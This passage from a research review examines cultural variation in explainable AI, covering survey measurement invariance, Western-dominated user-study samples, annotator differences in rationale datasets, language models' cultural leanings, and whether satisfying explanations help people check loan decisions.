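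Suppose the loading λ is 0.9 in two countries, but the intercept τ is 5.3 in one and 4.8 in the other. For a person whose satisfaction is one unit above zero, the expected answer is 6.2 in the first country and 5.7 in the second, although the two people are equally satisfied. Acquiescence can raise the intercept, a habit of using the ends of the scale can raise the loading, and a mistranslated item can change either.

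The table follows Leitgöb and colleagues' account of what each level of invariance permits.

| Level | What is the same in each country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The items reflect the same underlying attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the attitude is related to other things |
| Scalar | The loadings and the intercepts | Average levels of the attitude too |

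If the loadings are equal, researchers could ask whether satisfaction rises as steeply with age in India as in Germany. They would also need equal intercepts to say that Indians are more satisfied than Germans. They test for this by forcing first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across countries, and checking each time whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. Some methodologists think two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare averages, but simulations have given conflicting results.

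An invariance test can still miss a response style. If acquiescence raises the answers to all eight items of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by similar amounts, the whole increase can appear in the model as greater satisfaction. The risk is higher for a scale whose statements are all worded in the same direction.

Apparently no one has published a test of this scale's invariance across languages. Hoffman and colleagues developed and checked it in English. Newen and colleagues translated it for 196 German speakers and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.746. This shows that the German answers were reasonably consistent with one another, but not that a score of 30 means the same in German as in English, which any ranking of countries by score would assume.

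In research on trust in AI, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* found equal loadings across nationalities but only partly equal intercepts. If satisfaction with explanations behaves similarly, researchers can study what raises or lowers it in each country, but will have less reason to trust a ranking of countries by how satisfied people are.

### Does unequal measurement change the conclusions?

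Methodologists disagree about how much this matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance? An overstated problem with misconceived causes*, argue that when countries' averages are far apart, arithmetic alone can make a scale fail the test, even if people understand the questions the same way. They also found that such failures did not disturb a scale's relationships with other variables. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong, and that ignoring the problem can seriously distort results.

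Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace the invariance standards to concerns about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals, and consider them rarely suitable for comparing cultures. A small bias that could deny one student a university place might matter little in a comparison of national averages. One alternative is to check whether countries' scores correlate with outside indicators as expected. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, agree that invariance should not be a precondition for comparing countries, but doubt that such correlations can establish whether a comparison is valid. Their doubt seems justified, because a response style that varies with schooling would also correlate with many national indicators.

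The choice of method can affect how countries rank in a survey. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalyzed survey data on trust in scientists from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Because the intercepts differed across these places, though the loadings were equal, Yang and Ma used alignment, a method that adjusts for unequal measurement. This changed the rank of 62 places, typically by three positions and at most by 15, though the overall order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.971).

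Most of this movement came from dropping two of the four aspects of trustworthiness in the original score, not from the adjustment. Yang and Ma dropped those aspects because alignment had failed for them, and that step alone also changed the rank of 62 places. When they compared adjusted and unadjusted scores for the two remaining aspects, 36 places moved, typically by one, and the rank correlation was 0.995. The adjustment made little difference to the ranking where it worked, which supports the critics of strict testing, but it failed for the other two aspects.

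### A worked example

Suppose researchers show people in two countries both types of explanation for a loan refusal and ask them to rate how satisfying each is from 1 to 7. Country B is more collectivist than country A. The last row of the table shows the result if people in country A tended to rate everything half a point higher and the researchers subtracted that half point.

| | Internalist | Externalist | Average | Internalist minus externalist |
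|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Country B | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Country A, adjusted | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

Before the adjustment, country A seems more satisfied overall by 0.5 points, but response style could account for all of that difference. Comparing only the ratings of externalist explanations would be more misleading. Country A rates them higher, which seems to contradict Peters and Carman's prediction that people in collectivist cultures, such as country B, will favour them. After the adjustment removes the 0.5-point difference, country B rates them higher.

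The adjustment does not change the preference for internalist explanations within each country, because both of a country's averages in the model contain the same intercept, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The preference is 0.6 in country A and 0.2 in country B. The hypothesis is about the difference between these two preferences, which is 0.4 and in the predicted direction.

Subtraction does not remove every kind of response style. If people in country A favour the ends of the scale, they will also exaggerate the gap between the two explanations. If they stretch every distance from the midpoint of 4 by the same proportion, turning country B's average of 4.8 into 5.3 would take a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would raise country B's preference from 0.2 to about 0.33. Country A's preference is 0.6, so this habit could explain roughly a third of the 0.4 difference between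 the countries' preferences. Equal loadings would make such stretching less of a concern.

Subtraction also doesn't help if one of the explanations is badly translated. A clumsy translation of the bank's rule into country B's language would lower the rating of externalist explanations only in country B, and could hide support for the hypothesis. Using several wordings of each type of explanation would reduce this risk. Researchers should also show some participants only one explanation, as a bank would, in case the preference depends on seeing both.

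Even if the 0.4 difference were entirely cultural, people in both countries would still prefer the internalist explanation on average, so a bank that could send only one kind of letter would have no reason to send a different kind in country B.

### How much do the groups overlap?

Average differences say little about individuals. Suppose people's preferences, meaning their internalist rating minus their externalist one, have a standard deviation of 1.33 points in each country. Dividing 0.4 by 1.33 gives a standardised difference of 0.3. If preferences follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in both countries, two formulas show what this means, where d is the standardised difference and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z:

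- The overlap between the two distributions is 2Φ(−d/2), or about 88 per cent.
- The chance that a random person from country A has a stronger internalist preference than a random person from country B is Φ(d/√2), or about 58 per cent.

If the countries did not differ, the second figure would be 50 per cent. On the same assumptions, about 67 per cent of people in country A and 56 per cent in country B would prefer the internalist explanation. A designer who gave everyone in country B the externalist explanation because their culture is more collectivist would disappoint more than half of them.

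Researchers would need about 175 people in each country, all rating both explanations, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small. A study with 50 people per country could easily miss it, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

### Context, outcome and thinking style

Preferences also vary with things that have no obvious connection to culture. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, ran two studies in which people chose between explanations for loan decisions and for targeted advertisements. Each explanation either listed the factors that mattered most or gave a counterfactual, mentioned either three or six factors, and was either specific (naming a website the person had visited, for example) or more general.

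Counterfactuals were generally less popular, but people were less averse to them after a negative decision such as a refused loan. This makes sense, because a refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual what would have got her the loan, while a successful one learns only how she might have lost it. People preferred specific details for loans and more general ones for advertisements, and they tolerated moderate complexity.

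People who did better on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting but wrong answers, also had a stronger preference for specific details. The test measures how deliberately people think, not whether they think analytically or holistically.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of explanation in written scenarios that included loans, medical diagnoses, self-driving cars and film recommendations. One type gave all the causes of a decision, and another was a counterfactual. A third compared the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, and a fourth compared her with her own past self, when she had received the opposite decision. The last two compared her with people who had received the same decision, one briefly and the other in detail.

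Ahn and colleagues found that people's preferences among explanations depended on the person, the situation and how much mental effort the explanation took. Explanations that contrast the actual decision with an alternative, which many XAI researchers expect people to favour, were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand.

Neither study was designed to compare cultures, but both show how a cross-cultural experiment could go wrong. If participants in one country imagined being refused a loan and those in another imagined being approved, the outcome alone might explain a difference in how much they liked counterfactuals. Recruiting university graduates in one country and a broader sample in another could produce a difference in thinking style that is mistaken for a cultural one.

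They also suggest a way to judge whether culture matters enough to design for. An experiment could vary the outcome and the type of decision within each country, and record each person's thinking style and cultural values. If preferences differed by a full point between approvals and refusals but by only 0.2 between Germany and India, a bank would do better to vary its letters by outcome than by country. Nobody seems to have measured these effects in the same experiment, so we can't yet say which is larger.

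## Whose judgements set the standard for a good explanation?

Whatever effect culture turns out to have, developers need a standard for good explanations, and they take it from other people's judgements. Participants in user studies rate explanations, and designers adopt the types they rate highly. Annotators mark the words in a text that justify an answer, and researchers score models on how closely they match those marks. Raters choose between chatbot answers, and companies train language models to write the kind raters prefer. All these people could influence a loan refusal letter sent to an applicant in Lagos, even if none of them has been to Nigeria.

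### Participants in user studies

The best evidence on who takes part in XAI user studies comes from Peters and Carman's review of 206 papers. In July 2022 they searched three databases for studies published since 2012 that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. They excluded non-English papers and studies with five or fewer participants. Nearly 95 per cent of the remaining papers dated from 2019 or later.

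The two researchers read each paper separately and recorded where the participants came from, whether the authors showed any awareness that culture might limit their results, and whether the conclusions went beyond the population studied. Their classifications agreed well (Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| What the review recorded | Papers | Share |
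|---|---|---|
| No sign of awareness that culture might affect the results | 193 of 206 | 93.7% |
| No information on participants' country or region | 99 of 206 | 48.1% |
| Only WEIRD samples | 87 of 107 | 81.3% |
| Both WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples | 11 of 107 | 10.3% |
| Only non-WEIRD samples | 9 of 107 | 8.4% |
| Conclusions that went beyond the population studied | 75 of 107 | 70.1% |

The last four rows cover only the 107 papers that named a country or region. Of these, 53 had participants from the United States, 13 from the United Kingdom and 12 from Germany. Five had participants from China, four from India and two from Japan. One paper listed Africa without naming a country.

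If the 99 papers that named no place all had only WEIRD samples, the share across the whole review would be 90 per cent, and if none did, it would be 42 per cent. The true share is probably closer to the higher figure. Sixty of the 206 papers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and Peters and Carman cite research suggesting that about 80 per cent of its workers come from the United States. Researchers may also be more likely to mention a country when it is an unusual one.

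The figure for broad conclusions depends on a strict rule that classified a whole paper as unrestricted if it contained one sweeping claim, even if the authors were careful elsewhere. One such claim was that users "are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened. Peters and Carman made it acceptable by changing only "are" to "were". They argue that authors revise their papers several times and so believe any broad claims that remain. But many scientists write in the present tense out of habit, and some would surely agree, if asked, that their results might not hold in Korea.

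Broad claims appeared in 63 of the 87 papers with only WEIRD participants (72 per cent) and in five of the nine with only non-WEIRD participants (56 per cent), though nine papers are too few to show a real difference. Researchers everywhere seem to generalise from whoever they studied. Because they mostly studied Westerners, most of the general claims in the literature are based on Western participants.

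Generalising in this way is justified if culture makes no difference to how people respond to a certain type of explanation, because a sample from the United States is then as good as one from Japan. Peters and Carman accept this, but object that the researchers they reviewed almost never gave a reason to believe that culture makes no difference. The review therefore shows that evidence from outside the West is missing, not that explanations developed in the West fail elsewhere.

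Claims from user studies reach designers partly through literature reviews, so Peters and Carman also examined 34 reviews. Twenty-eight did not mention that culture or social context might change how people see explanations, and 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling. In one of the few exceptions, a 2019 review, Mueller and others noted clear cultural differences in preferences for simple or complex explanations. But on the same page they stated without qualification that people tend to prefer complex explanations if they can compare both kinds.

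Another claim on their list, from a widely read 2019 review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, is that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. A designer who accepts this will show the loan applicant only two or three factors. This may be good advice in general, but it would be sensible to test it in Korea, since Koreans dismissed so few facts as irrelevant in the detective-story experiment.

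The review has other limits. It would have missed research published in Chinese, which could be substantial given how much AI research China produces. It also had to use country as a stand-in for culture. Perhaps most importantly, the search is now more than four years old.

Later surveys do not update these figures. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covered 121 studies, of which only 56 reported participants' gender, only 34 reported how much participants knew about AI, and 81 had fewer than 100 participants. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues examined 158 user studies of explanations for recommendations, such as why a website suggests a film. They concluded that the participants did not necessarily represent the people who use such systems, but the papers they reviewed also stop at 2022. There appears to be no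 newer count of participants' countries across XAI research, so the proportion from outside the West may have grown since Peters and Carman's search.

### Studies from the Global South

In a second review, *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022) looked for XAI research on the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They combined eight terms for XAI with 24 terms such as "developing countries", "farmers" and "India". They searched between August and October 2021 and found 208 papers, of which 16 were relevant.

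All 16 papers had appeared since 2019. Google Scholar listed about 18,000 papers on XAI over the same three years, so the 16 amount to fewer than one in a thousand. This comparison is rough, because Google Scholar counts many papers that a careful reviewer would reject, but the field was certainly small. Okolo's own team wrote one of the 16, and Mary Carman, who co-wrote the review of 206 user studies, wrote another.

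Six of the papers were about India, five covered the Global South more broadly, and one each covered Brazil, Colombia, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Africa. Okolo and colleagues attribute India's lead to its many universities and corporate research laboratories. Their search terms may also have contributed, since the terms included India but not Brazil, Nigeria or Indonesia. However, the terms also included Kenya and South Africa, and only one paper was about Africa.

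Thirteen of the 16 papers applied a technical method such as SHAP, and all 13 used at least some data from the Global South. But only three of the 16 engaged with the system's intended users, and only one tried to deploy a system with them. Those three papers involved community health workers, sex workers, and the staff of a fashion company, all in India.

Local data can make a model's decisions more accurate without making its explanations more suitable. One of the papers used SHAP to explain predictions about loans on Kiva, a website that raises money for entrepreneurs in developing countries, and found a possible gender bias, which was useful to whoever runs the website. The borrowers supplied the data, but the researchers did not ask them whether they would accept a list of feature weights as a reason for failing to get a loan.

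### How researchers score a model's reasons

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers who work on language often compare a model's reasons with a stored set of human reasons. These come from rationale annotation, in which a person marks or states the reasons for a label. For example, an annotator might read a restaurant review, label it negative, and highlight the words that show the customer was unhappy.

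To get comparable reasons from a model, researchers use a method that gives each word a score for its importance and then keep the highest-scoring words. One such method follows the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each word as it processes the others) through its layers. Another starts from the output and works backwards, dividing the credit among the words. The two methods often produce unrelated scores for the same model, according to research cited by Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*

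Researchers then measure how far the two sets of words overlap. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's words that the model also picked. A measure called token-F1 combines them:

token-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A second measure, intersection over union, divides the number of words that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. Researchers usually count a result of at least 0.5 as a match and report the proportion of texts that match.

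Suppose a review reads "The staff were kind but the food arrived cold", and the model's three most important words are "but", "arrived" and "cold". The table compares these words with the ones chosen by three imaginary annotators, who all labelled the review negative.

| Words the annotator marked | Precision | Recall | Token-F1 | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 (no match) |
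| food, arrived, cold | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 (match) |
| but, the, food, arrived, cold | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 (match) |

The model's reasons are identical in every row, and none of the annotators has made a mistake. The score changes because some people mark only the decisive word while others include its context. If people in some cultures tend to consider more of the context relevant, as the theory of holistic thinking suggests, the same model could score differently with annotators in Seoul than with annotators in Chicago. Nobody seems to have tested this with annotators in different countries.

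These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, since a model may have relied on different words from the ones people would choose. A high score means only that the model's apparent reasons resemble the annotators' reasons, so it matters who the annotators were.

### Annotators of different ages and ethnic groups

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether models match some groups of annotators better than others. They believed their collection of rationales was the first to record annotators' demographic details. They used Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to find 744 people who identified as Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, or white. They divided each ethnic group into people aged 35 or under and people aged 38 or over, making six groups.

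Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked each person to label about ten texts and mark the words that justified the label. In two of the datasets, people judged whether a review was positive or negative, and in the third they answered multiple-choice common-sense questions. Many earlier projects had annotators justify a label that someone else had chosen, but this is prone to error, so the researchers had people justify their own.

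Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared reasons only for the 522 texts that all six groups had given the same label. Even on these, people marked different words as their reasons. One question was where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the expected answer was a bus depot. The researchers point out that one person might choose it because of "people standing" and another because of "a line outside". Young Black annotators' reasons had the least in common with those of other groups, especially for the reviews.

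The researchers compared these reasons with those of 16 language models, which generally aligned best with older and white annotators. For the reviews, the models matched older people better than younger people within each ethnic group, except on a set of film reviews, where they matched young white annotators better than older white annotators. There were no large differences between groups on the common-sense questions. Larger models mostly agreed less with people's reasons than smaller ones did, and their agreement was no more equal across groups.

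The differences between groups were modest. Average token-F1 across the 16 models was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. Some gap would appear even if the groups were the same, because the highest of six averages always exceeds the lowest. Averaging over 16 models doesn't remove this gap, because all of them were scored against the same annotations. The age difference is better evidence that the groups differ, because it went in the same direction in five of the six comparisons on reviews.

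A model can also choose the right labels for a group while giving reasons the group would not. The researchers found that agreement on labels did not predict agreement on reasons. A company that checked only whether its model was equally accurate for older and younger people would therefore have missed the difference.

This experiment compared ages and ethnic groups, not countries. It used English texts, and three quarters of the annotators reported speaking English very well. The ethnic categories were hard to apply, because many people whom Prolific listed as Latino described themselves as white in the survey, and the researchers replaced these annotators. The results make it plausible that annotators in Mexico and Canada would also mark different words, but they can't be used to estimate how large the difference would be. The models were also much smaller than today's chatbots, and they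 labelled texts instead of writing explanations.

### What happens to disagreement

Most datasets do not keep every annotator's reasons. Their creators usually take a majority vote on each word and treat the result as the correct rationale. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards legitimate disagreement, particularly about subjective matters such as whether a post is hateful.

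A majority vote can almost remove a minority's reasons from the record. Suppose that a fifth of the annotators come from a group whose members always mark a certain word, and that nobody else ever marks it. If three annotators chosen at random read each text, the word will win a majority only when at least two of them belong to the group:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The word is therefore kept in about 10 per cent of texts, although 20 per cent of annotators consider it important. Recruiting a more diverse set of annotators would help little if the vote then removed the judgements they added.

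Muscato and colleagues tested graded rationales, in which a word that one annotator in three marked gets a third of the full weight, on 20,000 English social media posts and 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians. They concluded that softer representations of this kind generally improved both the labels and the explanations, but the individual results are more mixed. On the English posts, a model trained on graded rationales had the highest token-F1 (0.68, against 0.65 for the best model trained on majority votes). On the Portuguese comments, the majority version did better (0.75 against 0.66). Token-F1 was calculated against the words most annotators marked, so it favours models trained to reproduce those words.

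Annotators agreed more about rationales for the Portuguese comments (0.62) than for the English posts (0.49), where 1 is perfect agreement. But two experts labelled each Portuguese comment as offensive or not, while the English posts had three annotators and three possible labels, so we can't conclude from these scores that Brazilians agree with one another more.

Individuals can differ in how they explain their judgements as much as one might expect cultures to. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied people who read two sentences, decided whether the first made the second true, and explained their answer in writing. In one dataset, one person used background knowledge about the world in 54 per cent of explanations, and another in 16 per cent. Even when four people chose the same answer, they often reached it by different kinds of reasoning, and some people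 who chose different answers gave similar explanations.

Such personal habits make small groups of annotators a poor guide to culture. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, trained a model to imitate the explanations of four annotators: three Chinese master's students and a German postdoctoral researcher. In both versions of their system, the imitations came closest in meaning to the German's explanations. This could reflect a Western bias, but he was also the oldest of the four and the only one with a doctorate, and he may have written more predictably. The study can't separate these possibilities because it had only one German annotator.

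Keeping each annotator's reasons and some details of their background would at least let later researchers look for cultural patterns. For instance, a bank could find out whether annotators in India and elsewhere consider different parts of a refusal letter important. Recording only the majority vote loses this information.

### Raters who train language models

Banks can now use language models to turn feature weights into prose, as in the credit system that Pratama and Tseng built. The wording then depends partly on raters who have never seen a loan application. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. If raters like brief, warm, confident explanations, the language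 model will tend to write them that way for everyone.

Little is known about who the raters are. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They were less uniformly Western than the participants in most XAI user studies. However, they worked from OpenAI's written instructions, so their choices reflected the company's idea of a good answer as well as their own. Searches found no similar description of the raters behind current models, and no study of whether raters in different countries prefer different explanations.

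Finished models' survey answers give some indirect evidence of whose outlook the models reflect. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) put the questions from a survey based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions to eight models, 50 times each, and compared the answers with national scores for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five of the models came closest to the United States. Two of those five were from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and their answers differed from China's scores by an average of more than 40 points on each dimension.

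Luther and Brown also tried telling the models which country to answer for. This brought seven of the eight closer to the requested countries overall, but when the country was France, all eight gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. A bank that asked a language model to write for French customers might get similar results. However, the survey covers values, such as the importance of free time, and doesn't directly measure what people think of explanations. The comparison also relies on Hofstede's scores, so it shares their problems. And because it includes only six countries, "closest to the United States" may just mean closest to a group of similar countries.

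The values could come from the raters, from the text on which the models were first trained, or from the company's guidelines. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, suspect that human feedback has made models sound like cheerful assistants, hiding cultural differences. When they asked ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, in English how often it would ideally feel various calm and pleasant emotions, its average rating was the maximum of 5 in all 100 runs, which is not how people answer. But they did not compare a model before and after it learned from raters, so they inferred this cause without testing it.

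### Causes of behaviour in Chinese and English

Language models learn from text in many languages, including people's explanations of each other's behaviour. A model might therefore cite character more often in English and circumstances more often in Chinese, like the newspapers that Morris and Peng compared in 1994. If so, two applicants refused by the same bank for the same reason could receive different kinds of explanation depending on the language of the refusal letter.

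In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. Its answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, ERNIE's answers shifted in the same way.

Sun and Wang (2025) dispute this in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. They object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, used four to 12 items for each task, and did not release the items. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of their four main experiments and tested them on eight models. In the attribution experiment, they found no overall effect of language. They concluded that the earlier results came from the particular models and tasks used, not from a stable cultural tendency. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which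 had published the original study, declined to publish the criticism.

The two teams disagree less about attribution than it seems. Sun and Wang found that three of their eight models responded differently in the two languages, including GPT and ERNIE, the models that Lu and colleagues had used. The original finding may hold for those models but not for most others. Sun and Wang also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. This could easily have hidden a difference, because a model already answering as a Chinese person in English would be less likely to change its answers in Chinese.

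Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the question's language separately from the effect of the country where the model was made. One of the colleagues is Kaiping Peng, who carried out the 1994 studies with Morris. The team gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a story, in English and in Chinese, about an employee who kept arriving late for work. They asked each model to rate ten possible reasons, some concerning the individual and others the group, and ran each combination of model and language 100 times. The first two rows of the table average the two models, and the last two average the two languages.

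| | Individual causes | Collective causes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 4.74 | 2.93 | 1.81 |
| Questions in Chinese | 4.68 | 3.05 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 2.81 | 1.86 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.75 | 3.17 | 1.58 |

Switching from English to Chinese moved the models' ratings in the direction research on people predicts, but only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. For individual causes, only ERNIE's ratings changed significantly; GPT-4o's did not. Both models rated individual causes far above collective ones in either language. This suggests that an applicant would not get a noticeably different kind of reason if she read her letter in Chinese.

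ERNIE gave more weight than GPT-4o to collective causes, as one might expect of a Chinese model, but it also gave slightly more weight to individual ones. The results of another task fit a simple cultural account even less well. People in East Asia tend to pair things by their relationship, such as a seagull with the sky, while Americans more often pair things of the same kind, such as a seagull with a dog. But GPT-4o paired things by relationship more often than ERNIE did, and ERNIE did so less often in Chinese than in English.

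Hu and colleagues take these contradictions as a sign that models have no human culture, only patterns that emerge from their data and training. Others find the idea of cultural models useful. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the cultural biases of AI models and how a cultural match between model and user affects creative work. Whether a model has a culture or only imitates one makes little difference to a refused applicant if the letter it writes is the same.

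The attribution results come from very little material. Hu and colleagues used one story, and repeating it 100 times shows how consistently a model answers that story but not how it would answer others. More importantly, all three teams asked models to judge why people behave as they do. None asked a model to explain a decision made by software, or asked readers whether they found the explanation satisfying. Researchers could easily study such explanations by giving a language model the same feature weights in English and Chinese, asking for a letter explaining the bank's decision in each language, and counting how often each letter mentions the bank's rules or the applicant's circumstances.

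They would probably use another language model to do the counting. Hu and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to analyse the written answers in their experiment, choosing one American and one Chinese model to guard against cultural bias. But Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek-V3 was one of the five models whose values were closest to those of the United States, so the two models may have had more in common than their origins suggest.

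## Does a satisfying explanation help people check or contest a decision?

Study participants and chatbot raters reward explanations they like, but someone who has to act on an explanation needs more than to like it. An employee reviewing the bank's refusals has to notice when the software is wrong and overrule it, and a refused applicant has to find something she can dispute or change. Several recent experiments measured both how much people liked an explanation and how well they did after reading it.

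### Explanations with no information

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but gives the reader no new information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. A bank might write, "We considered your income, savings and employment history and found that you did not meet our lending criteria."

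*Beyond Satisfaction* compared placebic explanations with actionable ones, which give information that could improve the reader's understanding. The 189 participants, all in the United States, had to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long someone will live.

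Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each one. A third saw only the answer, a third also read a placebic explanation, and a third also read an actionable one. For a single person who should claim at 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable one was that this person would live a long time and so should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

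| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had read actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had read placebic ones. They also earned larger accuracy bonuses than people who had read no explanation, although the difference in average error between those two groups was just short of statistical significance. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the software, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

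The measure of satisfaction was crude. It averaged three statements, only one of which concerned the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the software or working with it. Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped. The researchers could not establish whether these ratings differed between the groups or were equal, but people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). Participants may therefore have had some sense of whether they were learning, which the satisfaction measure did not capture.

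The experiment also tested learning rather than checking, because the software's answers were always correct. Still, a bank that surveyed its customers about satisfaction could easily miss that its letters explained nothing.

Whether an explanation seems to come from a person or a machine may also affect how much people trust it. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. A letter that explains nothing might therefore reassure a loan applicant more if a loan officer signed it.

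### Loan decisions with three kinds of explanation

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, studied a task closer to the bank reviewer's job. They work on predictive process monitoring, which uses software to forecast how a case such as a loan application will turn out. Their 179 participants decided whether to accept or reject four loan applications based on a Dutch lender's records. Each application came with the software's prediction, which was correct in two cases and wrong in two.

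Participants decided first with only the prediction, and again after seeing feature weights, a rule or a counterfactual. Chae and colleagues told half of them that the software was 96 per cent accurate and the other half that it was 63 per cent accurate, though everyone saw output from the same model. The table shows satisfaction on a five-point scale for each half separately, and the number of correct decisions out of four for both halves combined.

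| Explanation | Satisfaction ("96%" / "63%") | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 3.80 / 3.61 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Feature weights | 3.66 / 3.39 | 2.13 | 2.33 |
| Counterfactual | 3.41 / 3.19 | 2.07 | 2.38 |

Participants found counterfactual explanations the least satisfying, but only those who saw them improved significantly. Cau and Spano had found tentative evidence of the same pattern in their loan experiment.

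The counterfactual group started with the fewest correct decisions and ended with as many as the rule group, so some of its gain may only reflect a low start that was due to chance. Chae and colleagues also tested each group's improvement separately, which does not show that counterfactuals helped more than feature weights did. It is safer to conclude that the most satisfying explanation gave people no advantage.

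None of the explanations made people good at the task. All three groups ended with about 2.4 correct decisions out of four, compared with two from guessing. On average, they agreed with the software in more than three of the four cases, although it was right in only two.

A warning about the software may have helped people more than the choice of explanation did. Before seeing any explanation, participants who believed the software was 63 per cent accurate averaged about 0.25 more correct decisions than those who believed it was 96 per cent accurate. Both groups agreed with the software equally often, so the warned participants must have been better at picking which predictions to reject.

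### Accepting right and wrong decisions

Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow a wrong output and under-reliance when they override a correct one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice conducted in German, therefore separately counts how often people followed correct advice, followed wrong advice, overrode wrong advice and overrode correct advice.

A single accuracy figure is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. A bank's software makes 100 decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer checks them. The bank then switches to explanations that its staff find more satisfying, and the reviewer becomes more willing to accept the software's decisions, whether right or wrong.

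| | Old explanations | More satisfying explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct output | 64 | 76 |
| Overrides a correct output (under-reliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Overrides a wrong output | 8 | 3 |
| Follows a wrong output (over-reliance) | 12 | 17 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **72** | **79** |

With the new explanations, the reviewer catches three errors instead of eight. But accuracy rises from 72 to 79 per cent, so the bank might conclude that oversight had improved. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be more accurate still, with 80 correct decisions, but would catch no errors.

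Some evidence suggests that a satisfying explanation may not help people check a decision. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people can prefer and trust the version of a system with which they perform worse.

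People may defer to advice even without a persuasive explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could consult an AI that was usually wrong. Access to the AI almost stopped them from admitting they didn't know an answer, and they grew more confident while making more mistakes. Paying them for accuracy helped, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people who had no AI to consult. The advice suppressed the habit of admitting uncertainty, which should lead a bank reviewer to pass an unclear case to a colleague.

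### When people can see a mistake

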